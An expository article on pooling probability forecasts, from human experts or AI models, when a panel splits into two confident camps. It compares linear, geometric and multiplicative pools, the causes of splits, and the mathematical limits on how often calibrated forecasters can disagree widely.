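# Pooling Forecasts and Ratings When AI Models or Experts Split into Two Confident Camps

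## What happens when a split panel is reduced to one number

Opinion pooling means combining several people's probabilities for the same event into one probability. A climate panel may have to give its government a single figure for planning, and a forecasting website with hundreds of contributors publishes a single figure for each question. AI developers also pool answers when they put a question to several language models, or to one model many times, and combine the results. The formula for combining them is called a pooling rule. The most familiar rule is the average, which Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace to a 1961 statistics paper and perhaps to Laplace.

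People want the single number for different reasons. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), the philosophers Elkin and Pettigrew start with three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. A policymaker might want a summary of their views. Someone else might want to score their record as a group over the years, revise her own opinion, or act on their behalf. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single rule suits every occasion, and Dietrich and List agree. They also ask whether the members should adopt the result as their own belief (a consensus) or use it only when they speak for the group (a compromise).

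For the epidemiologists, the choice of rule makes little difference, since the three rules that philosophers discuss most give 50%, 49% and 47%. It matters far more when a panel splits into camps, groups whose members give similar, confident reports that conflict with the other group's. Suppose ten forecasters, either people or AI models, estimate the probability that some event will happen by the end of next year. Five say 2% and five say 90%. Standard pooling rules give results ranging from 46% down to about 1 in 4,800.

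### Odds, log odds and the scoring of forecasts

Most of that difference comes from the scale on which a rule averages. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 2% is odds of 1 to 49. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 2.20 for 90%, −3.89 for 2%, and zero for 50%.

Log odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. By Bayes' rule, a new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how probable the evidence is if the event will happen to how probable it is if the event won't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The scale also stretches near 0% and 100%, so going from 2% to 1% is about as large a step in log odds as going from 50% to 67%. On this scale, the low camp in the example is much further from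 50% than the high camp, because 98% is as far from 50% as 2% is, and nobody on the panel went that high.

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance should occur. Checking this requires a record of many forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early table of such a record, covering 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts put wet and dry occasions in roughly the right order, but the high probabilities were much too high.

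Brier's name has stuck to the score he proposed in the same paper. In its usual modern form, for n yes-or-no questions, it is

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his own scores run from 0 to 2.) The score is *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Brier wanted exactly this, having watched forecasters hedge to please the verification system.

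He also warned that calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In his worked example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who knew that frequency in advance and announced a 30% chance every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale. The actual forecasts scored a better 0.19, because they gave rain a high probability on most of the wet occasions and a low probability on most of the dry ones. A pooled number that falls between two camps can likewise be well calibrated and still give the reader very little information.

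### What the rules make of the panel

The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, five reports of 2% and five of 90% give 46%. The blog essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes the situation in which averaging this way is clearly right. One source has the correct probability, the others add no information, and nobody can tell which source that is.

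The *geometric pool* averages the log odds and converts the result back into a probability. The average of −3.89 and 2.20 is −0.85, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, or 30%. Dietrich and List recommend this pool when the members share all their information and differ only in how they interpret it.

The *multiplicative pool* adds the log odds instead of averaging them as the geometric pool does, so it counts every report as a separate piece of evidence. Dietrich and List reserve it for members whose information is private. With five reports of 2% (odds of 1/49) and five of 90% (odds of 9), the odds multiply to about 1 to 4,784, or 0.02%. This simple form also makes the strong assumption that everyone started from 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts start at 50%, gather independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Together their evidence justifies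 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, it would justify 50%. The right answer can therefore be below or above the same two reports, depending on where the experts started.

*Extremising* pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log odds by a number above 1. With a factor of 2.5, which analysts have tried on real forecasting questions, the geometric pool's log odds go from −0.85 to −2.12, and its probability falls from 30% to 11%. Multiplicative pooling of ten reports is equivalent to extremising their geometric pool by a factor of ten.

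The *median* is the middle report when the reports are ranked. A panel of ten has no single middle report, so the median is by convention halfway between the fifth and sixth. Here those are 2% and 90%, so the median is 46%.

The table gives all five results for the split panel, alongside two other panels of ten. In one, the members are spread evenly at 1%, 11%, 21% and so on up to 91%, and in the other, they all say 46%.

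| Rule | Five at 2%, five at 90% | Evenly spread, 1% to 91% | All ten at 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Median | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Geometric pool | 30% | 40% | 46% |
| Geometric pool, extremised by 2.5 | 11% | 27% | 40% |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.02% | 1.7% | 17% |

The split column has a gap between 46% and 0.02% because 2% is further from 50% in log odds than 90% is. The more a rule adds up log odds, the more that difference affects its result. If the low camp had said 10%, the exact mirror of 90%, every rule in the table would have given 50%.

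The median is 46% only because the panel is evenly split, which puts it halfway between the two camps. An eleventh forecaster would move it to 2% by joining the low camp or to 90% by joining the high camp. The same forecaster would move the linear pool only to 42% or 50%, and the geometric pool to 25% or 36%. One person can therefore determine the median of an evenly split panel, even though people often choose the median because a few extreme forecasts have little effect on it.

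Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, give one reason why the choice among these rules depends partly on what the user cares about. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject will receive a Brier score, where lower is better, and could simply copy a panel member picked at random. The linear pool guarantees her the largest average improvement over copying, whether or not the event happens. In the example, copying scores 0.49 on average if the event happens and 0.41 if it doesn't, while reporting 46% scores 0.29 or 0.21, an improvement of about 0.19 either way. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced near-certainty much more heavily, the geometric pool provides this guarantee. A user therefore has some reason to prefer log odds if she thinks the difference between 1% and 0.1% is important, and less if she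 would round both to zero.

### Split, spread out, or agreed

The first panel in the table shows bimodal disagreement: the reports cluster around two separate values, with little in between. The second panel's reports are spread widely without forming camps, and several members would be fairly comfortable with a figure in the forties. The third panel's members are unsure, and all agree on 46%. Someone who receives only the linear pool or the median gets the same 46% from all three panels.

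All ten members of the split panel are at least 44 points away from 46% and would call it badly wrong. Publishing it as the panel's view is false consensus, meaning a pooled report that hides a split or presents a view no member holds as the group's. The geometric pool's 30% has the same problem.

Reporting the standard deviation along with the average does not always reveal a split. The standard deviation distinguishes the split panel, at 44 points, from the evenly spread one, at 29. But a panel with five forecasters at 17% and five at 75% has two clear camps and the same average (46%) and standard deviation (29 points) as the evenly spread panel.

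Two clusters of reports are also easy to confuse with a two-humped probability distribution. On a yes-or-no question, each forecaster gives a single number, and the clusters exist only across the panel. On a question about a quantity, such as the year something will happen, each forecaster gives a whole distribution. A forecaster who expects the event soon if a bill passes and much later if it fails can reasonably give a distribution with two humps. Ten people might all hold that same distribution without disagreeing about anything.

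### Three tests for a pooled number

Three tests are useful for judging any pooled number. It passes the recovery test if a reader can recover the split from it, the calibration test if it is calibrated, and the decision test if someone who sees only that number would make the same decision as she would after seeing every report.

No single number passes the recovery test. Many rules, including the linear pool, the geometric pool and the median on a yes-or-no question, respect unanimity, meaning that if all ten forecasters give the same probability, the pool is that probability. If such a rule turns the split panel into some number r, it also turns ten forecasts of r into r, so a reader who receives r can't know whether there were two camps or none. This argument doesn't apply to the extremised and multiplicative pools, which make even a unanimous panel's probability more extreme, as the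 last column of the table shows. They still fail the test because they depend only on the average log odds and the size of the panel, and ten forecasters who all say 30% have the same average log odds as the split panel. The extremised pool gives 11% for both panels, and the multiplicative pool gives 0.02% for both.

A single number can preserve all ten reports if they are written one after another as its decimals, giving 0.02020202029090909090. But anyone who used that number as a probability would be acting on 2% and ignoring half the panel. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a more practical rule, which returns the set of the members' probabilities, here 2% and 90%, instead of one number. The set shows both camps but not their sizes. A closely related rule returns the whole interval from 2% to 90%, which no longer shows that nobody gave a probability in between.

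A single pooled number can be calibrated, at least in principle. To test this, one would collect many questions on which the panel split in just this way and count how often the event happened. The linear pool is calibrated for such splits if the event happened 46% of the time, and the geometric pool is if it happened 30% of the time. The frequency could also be 2% or 90%, if one camp is reliably better informed. The arithmetic of pooling does not determine which frequency is correct. The two camps can't both be calibrated on those questions, although each may be perfectly calibrated over all its forecasts.

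Extremising is especially risky on a split panel. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) analyses a pool very similar to the geometric one, under a model in which forecasters hold different pieces of information. In that model, a small push outwards is more likely to improve the pool than to harm it on any non-trivial problem, but improvement is not guaranteed. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for measuring the push from the base rate, the frequency with which events of that kind usually happen, rather than from 50%. Across several public data sets, its method pulled the average back towards the base rate in between 18% and 73% of cases. This pull was needed more often when the reports fell on both sides of the base rate. The example panel's reports do so for any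 base rate between 2% and 90%, so there is reason to doubt that a factor that works well on ordinary panels will work well on this one.

The decision test depends on what the reader can do. Neyman and Roughgarden open with a meteorologist whose weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%, and a governor who wants one number before she decides whether to evacuate. Suppose the ten forecasters report to a similar customer, who can pay 40 for a precaution that prevents a loss of 100. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 40%, so she would buy it if given the linear pool's 46% but not if given the geometric pool's 30%. If she must decide today, and would trust the two camps equally after seeing all the reports, she would arrive at 46% herself, so the linear pool passes the test.

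Now suppose she can wait a week, and an inquiry during that week could establish which camp has the right probability. Half the time she would learn that it is 2%, skip the precaution and face an expected loss of 2. The other half she would learn that it is 90% and pay the 40. Her average cost would fall from 40 to 21, so the inquiry is worth up to 19 to her. If ten forecasters agreed on 46%, she would receive the same pooled figure but have no reason to commission an inquiry. The pooled figure therefore fails the decision test once she can also choose to find out more. How much she could find out depends on why the two camps disagree.

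## Why camps form, and how often well-informed forecasters can split

Suppose the ten forecasters are estimating the chance that regulators will approve a new drug by the end of next year. Five say 2% and five say 90%. Competent and honest forecasters can split like this, though an onlooker may suspect that one camp is incompetent or has an interest in the answer. Many consumers explain conflicting health advice by the credibility of the experts, according to *Why do experts disagree?*, a study that draws on earlier literature and interviews with experts. Such a split among competent and honest forecasters can have several causes, and the right response depends on the cause.

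A panel's organiser can first check whether the split is stable by asking the question again in slightly different words. If members often switch sides, the camps are mostly noise, and averaging each member's repeated answers will remove much of it. If they keep returning to the same sides, the split has a systematic cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies disagreements among people who label text for language research, makes the same distinction between systematic and random variation.

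### Five causes of a split

The camps may have different evidence. Perhaps the low camp has read that the company halted its main trial last week, and the high camp hasn't. This can happen to AI forecasters that search the web. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) took 150 open questions from prediction markets and queried four commercial search services about each one every two days. They stored the pages and later had language models forecast from them. For the same question on the same day, the services returned largely different pages. Switching the service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, which was more than the difference between the best and worst models, and more than the 0.035 difference between the scores of the markets' opening prices and a constant forecast of 50%. The study didn't count camps, so it doesn't establish how often different search results would split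 a panel.

Their method does suggest a check: giving all ten forecasters the same fixed set of documents and asking again. If the camps merge, the new forecasts should replace the old ones. Someone who could have read about the halted trial has no reason to settle for the linear pool's 46%. If the forecasters can't share what they know, perhaps because it is confidential, adding up log odds from the right starting point is a better substitute than averaging.

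Forecasters who have read the same documents may still split into camps because they have different priors, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence, or different models of how the world works. One camp might start from the record of similar drugs, most of which failed, and the other from a biological mechanism it finds convincing. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) shows similar splits among forecasting models that had the same data and were almost equally accurate. Of 173 such models of the Bitcoin price, 75 predicted a rise over the following week and 98 predicted a fall. Of 332 models of electricity demand in Queensland, 165 predicted a peak on the same evening and 167 predicted one on the following morning. Averaging those times would put the peak overnight, when none of the models expected it.

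Neither camp of these models had evidence that the other lacked, and their past accuracy gave little reason to prefer one camp to the other. It would help to get a new observation that the camps predict differently, preferably before the decision. Until then, a user can keep both forecasts and weight them by how much she trusts each camp's assumptions.

Sometimes the camps are answering different questions. If the high camp counts approval by any national regulator and the low camp counts only approval by the American one, 90% and 2% may both be good forecasts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes the same problem among people who compare AI systems' answers. Its taxonomy comes from reading 100 disagreements from each of two datasets. Many of them arose because the prompt was ambiguous and each answer addressed a different, valid interpretation. To check for this, the organiser can have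 every forecaster write down exactly what would count as a yes before seeing the others' numbers. If the definitions differ, the organiser should ask two questions and publish two forecasts, because the average of 46% is not a forecast for either question.

Differences in standards or values affect ratings, such as whether a drug is safe enough or an AI system's answer is acceptable, more than they affect the probability of a dated event. *Diverging Preferences* also found that raters disagreed because of their tastes in style and format, and over whether a system should have refused a request. Language models also seem to apply their own standards. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) examined models' scores for companies' calls with investors. The spread among the models had no significant relation to any of five later outcomes, including the spread of analysts' forecasts and trading volume.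 If the models had disagreed because the calls were ambiguous, analysts and traders should have disagreed more about those calls too. The null result can't rule out ambiguity, but it fits better with model-specific standards.

To check whether the camps differ in their standards, the organiser can ask each member how probable a serious side effect is, and then how probable it would have to be for them to reject the drug. If the camps agree on the risk but differ on the threshold, more medical evidence is unlikely to bring them together. She should then report how many members hold each standard, rather than an average that perhaps no member would defend, and leave the choice to whoever has the authority to make it.

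Finally, a whole camp may have copied the same error. If all five low forecasters took the date of the regulator's decision from one mistaken news report, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that report. To check for this, the person pooling the forecasts can ask for sources, trace them back, and see whether the same members were wrong together on earlier questions. If she finds an error, the camp should correct it and forecast again. If she can establish only that the five relied on one source, and not whether it was right, she can count them as one forecaster, which raises the linear pool from 46% to 75%.

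Agreement among language models deserves the same suspicion, because models can share errors without copying one another. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested groups of models that simulated the answers of human populations. Disagreement among the models was a good warning of errors in the estimated differences between populations, but a noticeably worse warning of errors in absolute levels. An error that every model shares produces no disagreement. Agreement was not very reassuring either. Of the estimated differences that the test could settle, 64% were invalid. After the fifth with the most disagreement was removed, 55% of the rest were still invalid.

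*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) found that neither a model's maker nor its size reliably predicted how far its answers fell from the consensus, although individual models did have characteristic positions. An organiser should therefore identify camps from the models' answers.

Several of these causes can act at once. The wording and the sources are usually the easiest to check, and the next easiest step is to give both camps the same documents. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about priors or values, which are harder to change.

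### A limit on wide splits

Of the five causes, only different evidence requires no mistake or deeper disagreement. But there is a mathematical limit on how often it can produce a wide split.

The limit assumes a common prior. In his game theory textbook, Bonanno (2015) defines this as a single initial probability distribution from which each person's present beliefs follow once she updates it on what she knows. Two such forecasters would agree if they had the same information. Let X and Y be their probabilities for some event, and let d be a number between 0 and 1/2. Then

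P(|X − Y| ≥ 1 − d) ≤ 2d/(1 + d)

The left-hand side is the chance that the two probabilities differ by at least 1 − d. For a gap of 90 points, d is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. For the drug panel's gap of 88 points, d is 0.12 and the limit is about 21%. *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) posed this bound and proved it for forecasters who each have only two possible reports. *Contradictory Predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) proved the general case with a much longer argument.

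Burdzy and Pitman also give a short proof of a slightly looser limit, 2d, that shows why a limit exists. If two forecasters differ by at least 88 points, one must be at 12% or below and the other at 88% or above, so one of them is badly wrong whatever happens. When a calibrated forecaster says 12% or less, the event happens at most 12% of the time, and when they say 88% or more, it fails to happen at most 12% of the time. Each forecaster can therefore be badly wrong on at most 12% of all occasions. Every wide split involves at least one such error, so two forecasters can split this widely on at most 24% of occasions. The exact bound is 21%.

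The restriction to d below 1/2 is necessary. For an event that happens half the time, one forecaster might always say 50%, while another always knows the answer and says 0% or 100%. Both are perfectly calibrated, and they differ by 50 points every time.

An example with d = 0.1 reaches the bound exactly. Suppose a rocket launches on schedule unless a valve fails or the weather turns bad. Of every 11 scheduled launches, nine go ahead, a valve failure stops one, and bad weather stops another. An engineer can see only the valve, and a meteorologist can see only the weather.

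| Situation | Probability | Engineer | Meteorologist | Linear pool | Launch on schedule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 9/11 | 90% | 90% | 90% | Always |
| Valve fails | 1/11 | 0% | 90% | 45% | Never |
| Bad weather | 1/11 | 90% | 0% | 45% | Never |

The engineer finds a sound valve on 10 occasions out of 11, and the rocket launches on nine of those, so her 90% forecast is exactly right. Her 0% forecast when the valve has failed is also right, and the meteorologist's forecasts are equally accurate. They differ by 90 points on 2 of every 11 occasions, or 18%, and the rocket never launches on those occasions, yet the linear pool gives a launch a 45% chance. When both forecast 90%, neither fault is present and the launch is certain, so the linear pool's 90% is too low.

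The geometric pool gives the correct 0% for the splits in this example, but only because a report of exactly zero overrides any other report short of 100%. The same construction works for a pair who say 2% and 90%, like the two camps. They can split on as many as 18.5% of occasions, with the event happening in only 2% of those splits, while the linear pool gives 46% and the geometric pool 30%. (The general limit of 21% is a little higher because it covers every gap of at least 88 points, and reaching it takes reports of 0% and 88%.) The forecaster who says 90% could instead have the decisive information, so that the event happens in 90% of the splits, but calibration would then allow this pair to split on at most about 4% of occasions.

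Burdzy and Pal's own example reverses the launch example. One forecaster says 10% and the other 100%, and the event is certain to happen whenever they split. The linear pool gives 55%. A wide split between calibrated forecasters can therefore indicate that the answer is nearly certain, but someone has to find out what the better-informed forecaster knows.

### What a record of splits can prove

The limit can be read as a frequency over many questions. Burdzy and Pitman show that it holds for any two forecasters who are both calibrated for the same event, and the same reasoning applies to a set of questions on which both are calibrated. If two forecasters differ by 88 points or more on well over 21% of a long list of questions, they therefore lack a common prior, or at least one of them is miscalibrated. Counting the splits can't identify who is at fault, but it can be done before any outcomes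 are known, which is useful for questions that will take decades to resolve.

A single split doesn't prove that forecasters have different priors or are miscalibrated, since the engineer and the meteorologist have a common prior and are perfectly calibrated. A short list of questions proves little, because two forecasters whose true rate of splitting was exactly at the 21% limit would still split on four or more out of ten unrelated questions about 15% of the time. The list also must not be a collection of known controversies, because if questions are chosen because the forecasters split on them, the rate will be high however good the forecasters are. Staying below the limit doesn't prove a common prior either, because two people with very different priors may have faced few questions on which the difference mattered.

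Wide disagreement can be more likely in larger panels. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, proved that the chance that at least one pair among n forecasters is that far apart is at most n × d/(1 + d) or 1, whichever is smaller.

| Gap of at least | Limit for two forecasters | Limit for any pair among ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99 points | 2% | 10% |
| 95 points | 10% | 48% |
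| 90 points | 18% | 91% |
| 88 points | 21% | No limit |
| 80 points | 33% | No limit |

With ten forecasters and a gap of 88 points, the formula gives 107%, so it sets no limit. The 21% applies only to two forecasters named in advance, not to the two panel members who are furthest apart. But a single dissenter can create a gap, while the drug panel splits five against five, and the counting argument behind the looser limit still restricts even splits. Ten calibrated forecasters can make at most 1.2 bad errors per question on average (ten times 12%). An even split across 88 points means that five of them have made a bad error, so such splits can occur on at most 24% of questions.

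Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. In the launch example, one exchange of probabilities is enough for agreement, because the meteorologist who hears the engineer say 0% realises that the valve has failed. In an example from Bonanno, agreement takes two exchanges. Two scientists start at 75% for a proposition, run different experiments and arrive at 86% and 71%. After emailing each other their numbers they are at 78% and 88%, and after a second exchange both are at 78%. The proposition is false, so they have agreed on a probability further from the truth than their original 75%. For the drug panel, the theorem is a reason to show each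 camp the other's probabilities and ask again, several times if necessary. If the camps still don't move, their members probably have different priors, or do not treat the other camp's forecasts as evidence.

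## Averaging the probabilities

When the camps have seen each other's numbers and still disagree, whoever has to publish a single figure usually averages. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, describe the linear pool as typically the method of choice, although statisticians have developed several others. For n members, its formula is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

where A is an event, Pᵢ(A) is member i's probability for it, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed numbers that add up to 1, none of them negative. Equal weights give the drug panel 46%. The formula also covers what Dietrich and List call a dictatorship, in which one member has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0.

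### Two axioms that leave only the average

A panel usually has opinions about several connected events. For example, the drug might end the year approved, rejected or still undecided, and each member divides 100% among the three outcomes. Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980, and McConway in 1981, that with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy two axioms. *Eventwise independence* means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. *Unanimity preservation* means that if the members all agree on the probability of every event, the pooled probabilities match theirs.

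The result is surprising because averaging appears in neither axiom, but the argument is short. Suppose that members move probability from rejection to approval and leave "undecided" alone. By eventwise independence, the pooled probability of "undecided" stays the same. The pooled probabilities must add up to 100%, so the total for approval and rejection also stays the same, however each member divides her share between them. In particular, all the members could put their whole share on approval and none on rejection, or the reverse. The two axioms together imply that the pool then gives 0% to the outcome that everyone gives 0%. It follows that the same function f gives both pooled probabilities, and that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), where x and y list the members' probabilities for approval and rejection. The only such functions that stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, and unanimity preservation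 makes the weights add up to 1.

The argument depends on holding a third outcome fixed, so it fails for a yes-or-no question. The geometric pool also satisfies both axioms there, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer 46% to 30% for the drug panel.

With three outcomes, the geometric pool violates eventwise independence. This pool averages each outcome's probability geometrically and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the low camp divides its remaining 98% into 97% for rejection and 1% for "undecided", while the high camp divides its remaining 10% into 1% for rejection and 9% for "undecided". The geometric pool then gives approval a probability of 51%. If the form had offered only "approved" and "not approved", the geometric pool would have given 30% for the same ten people with the same opinions. The linear pool gives 46% on either form.

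Dietrich and List offer two practical arguments for eventwise independence. One is that whoever draws up the list of questions can't shift the answer to one of them by adding or removing others. McConway showed that the axiom is equivalent to immunity to this kind of manipulation. The other argument is convenience, since a panel can deal with one event at a time.

One objection to the axiom is that it discards information. Dietrich and List ask why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on what members think of that combination, when they also have separate opinions about snow and about wind. Linear pooling can also make two events related when every member considers them unrelated. This objection is weaker than it seems, because geometric and multiplicative pooling can do the same, and some judgements that events are unrelated are accidental and need not be preserved.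 Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair representation of the members, but not epistemically, as the best use of what they know.

Unanimity preservation requires the pool to match any probability that all members share. This is reasonable when members have the same information and read it in the same way, but much less plausible when their information is private. The engineer and the meteorologist each gave the rocket launch a 90% chance, but between them they had ruled out both possible faults, so the launch was certain.

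### Why a weight cannot change with the topic

The theorem also prevents organisers from varying a member's weight from event to event, as many would like to do. The same function f must apply to every event, so an expert on regulators, for example, can't get more weight on whether the agency will meet its deadline than on whether the drug works.

Ignoring this restriction produces probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose the low camp gives 2% to approval and 49% to each of the other two outcomes, while the high camp gives 90%, 5% and 5%. If the low camp gets three-quarters of the weight on approval and half the weight on the other outcomes, the averages are 24%, 27% and 27%, which total 78%. Rescaling them to 100% would raise approval to 31%, but that figure violates eventwise independence because it depends on opinions about the other two outcomes.

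Hill (2026) recounts in *Confidence, aggregation and decision* that statisticians suggested event-by-event weights in the early 1980s and soon found that the resulting rules were not well defined. Critics have objected ever since that linear pooling gives each expert a single weight for all events. This is a drawback for a split panel, because camps often form around different kinds of expertise.

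### The distribution that covers both camps

There is another route to the linear pool, which starts from how badly a single distribution would serve each member. The relative entropy from a member's distribution p to a pooled distribution q is

R(p‖q) = Σ p(ω) × log(p(ω)/q(ω))

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes ω. It is the loss that someone who believes p should expect, under the logarithmic score, if she has to report q instead. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* uses this measure (also known as Kullback-Leibler divergence) to score pooled distributions, and the linear pool is the distribution with the lowest weighted average loss.

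To see why, suppose we pick a member at random, with chances equal to the weights, and then draw an outcome from her distribution. Outcomes drawn this way follow the weighted average of the members' distributions, so that average is the best single report, because the logarithmic score is proper. For the drug panel's yes-or-no question, the members lose 0.48 on average, in natural logarithms, if the report is 46%. They lose 0.53 if it is 30%, 1.08 if it is 90%, and 1.60 if it is 2%.

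The loss becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to something that a member with positive weight thinks possible, so a distribution that minimises the average loss has to leave room for whatever any such member expects. Suppose one camp gives 90% to approval, 9.9% to "undecided" and 0.1% to rejection, and an equally large camp gives the same figures in reverse. The linear pool is about 45%, 10% and 45%, so both camps' favoured outcomes remain likely. The geometric pool is about 19%, 62% and 19%. Most of its probability falls on "undecided", which neither camp thinks likely, because each camp nearly rules out the other's favoured outcome. *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections* (Ortega, 2024) compares averaging to "or", because it keeps what either camp expects, and geometric pooling to "and", because it keeps what both can accept.

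This is a good reason to average if the user must prepare for anything a competent camp expects. It doesn't show that averaging is correct in general, because the same kind of argument leads to the geometric pool when relative entropy is measured in the opposite direction. With only two outcomes, coverage just means choosing a probability somewhere between those of the two camps.

The random draw also suggests what the weights could mean. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, read each weight as the user's degree of belief that this member's distribution is the appropriate one. When new data arrive, the user multiplies each weight by the probability that the member had given to those data, and rescales. A member who predicted the data well gains influence. (If the weights stay fixed instead, it matters whether the panel updates before or after pooling, so the linear pool lacks the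 property known as external Bayesianity.)

### Calibrated members, underconfident average

Averaging calibrated forecasts doesn't generally produce a calibrated forecast. Suppose an event happens half the time, and each of two forecasters sees a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. The clues are independent given the outcome. Each forecaster correctly says 80% after a favourable clue and 20% after an unfavourable one.

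| Clues | How often | Linear pool | Event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One of each | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both unfavourable | 34% | 20% | 6% |

The pool is underconfident, meaning its probabilities are too close to the base rate. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010, following work by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, that any average of differing calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event is miscalibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan later extended the result to forecasts of quantities, for which averaged distributions are too wide. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters (2017)* states that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is, in expectation, closer to the base rate than a calibrated version of it would be.

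This happens because the average varies less than the individual forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) equals the variance of the forecast. The pool's covariance with the outcome is therefore the average of the members' variances, which is 0.09 in the example. But the forecasts don't always move together, so they partly cancel out, and the pool's variance is only 0.061. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives 1.47, so each one-point rise in the pool goes with a rise of about 1.5 points in the event's frequency. No choice of positive weights brings that ratio down to 1 unless the members always agree.

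An underconfident pool can still be useful. In the example, each forecaster alone has a Brier score of 0.16, the pool scores 0.13, and a calibrated version of the pool would score 0.12, so averaging achieves most of the available improvement.

The theorem describes the whole record of forecasts and doesn't necessarily hold for each split. In the middle row of the table, the pool gives 50%, which is exactly right. When the split is lopsided, the pool can be wrong. In one of Gneiting and Ranjan's examples, the probability of an event depends on the sum of two independent, normally distributed pieces of evidence, and each of two forecasters sees one piece. If both pieces have a variance of 1, and one forecaster says 2% while the other says 90%, the event happens about 14% of the time, but the linear pool gives 46%.

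Gneiting and Ranjan correct the average by passing it through an adjustable curve, the distribution function of a beta distribution. A suitable curve would turn 80% into 94% in the example and leave 50% unchanged. But the curve acts only on the average, so it would correct the 46% from a split panel and the 46% from a unanimous one in the same way.

### When the members are overconfident

All of this assumes that the forecasters are calibrated, and real ones often aren't. Suppose each forecaster in the two-clue example says 95% after a favourable clue and 5% after an unfavourable one. Both are badly overconfident, since each clue is right only 80% of the time. When both clues are favourable, their average is 95%, and the event happens 94% of the time. When the clues conflict, their average is 50%, which is still right. The average is therefore almost perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score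 is 0.12, compared with 0.18 for either forecaster alone.

According to the review *Forecast combinations (2022)*, Hora demonstrated in 2004, both in theory and on data, that linear pooling can improve calibration in this way. Both results occur because linear pooling tends to pull forecasts inwards, which does harm when the members' confidence was justified and helps when they were too confident.

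Averaging works only if the members differ. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, they would always agree, and the pooled forecast would be 95% for an event that happens 80% of the time. *Forecast combinations* reports the same limitation for overconfident experts with low diversity, and *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem (2014)* finds that the linear pool tends towards underconfidence as diversity grows. A panel of two camps has low diversity within each camp and high diversity between them. Averaging the five low forecasts with one another changes nothing, however overconfident they are, so all the correction comes from averaging the two camps together. Trimming, the remedy in that paper, leaves out some of the outlying forecasts before averaging. It doesn't help an evenly split panel, because dropping the two lowest and the two highest forecasts leaves three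 at 2% and three at 90%, which still average 46%.

Counting how often forecasters split widely can help a user tell whether they are overconfident. The overconfident pair are 90 points apart on 32% of questions, while calibrated forecasters can be that far apart on at most 18%. Averaging may therefore be a sensible correction for a panel that splits this widely and this often.

Language models provide a recent case in which averaging did well. *Two Heads Are Better Than One (2026)* examined one group of forecasters with 1,557 questions in common, 779 of which formed the test set. It paired eight of the weaker forecasters in all 28 possible ways and combined each pair with weights learned from data. Linear pooling matched or beat the group's benchmark for 27 pairs, while pooling on the log-odds scale did so for only two. The best linear pair had a Brier score of 0.152, against 0.173 for the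 best log-odds pair. The group was a case study of linear pooling's success, so 27 out of 28 is not a result to expect elsewhere. But both rules combined the same forecasters, so the choice of rule clearly mattered.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

A panel can also contain two camps even when all the reports are identical. Hill's example is a central bank committee made up of Laura, who specialises in the labour market, and Ray, who specialises in real estate. They are considering raising interest rates, and the decision depends on whether this would do only limited harm to both sectors.

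| Probability of limited harm to | Labour market | Real estate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ray | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 50% | 50% | 9% |

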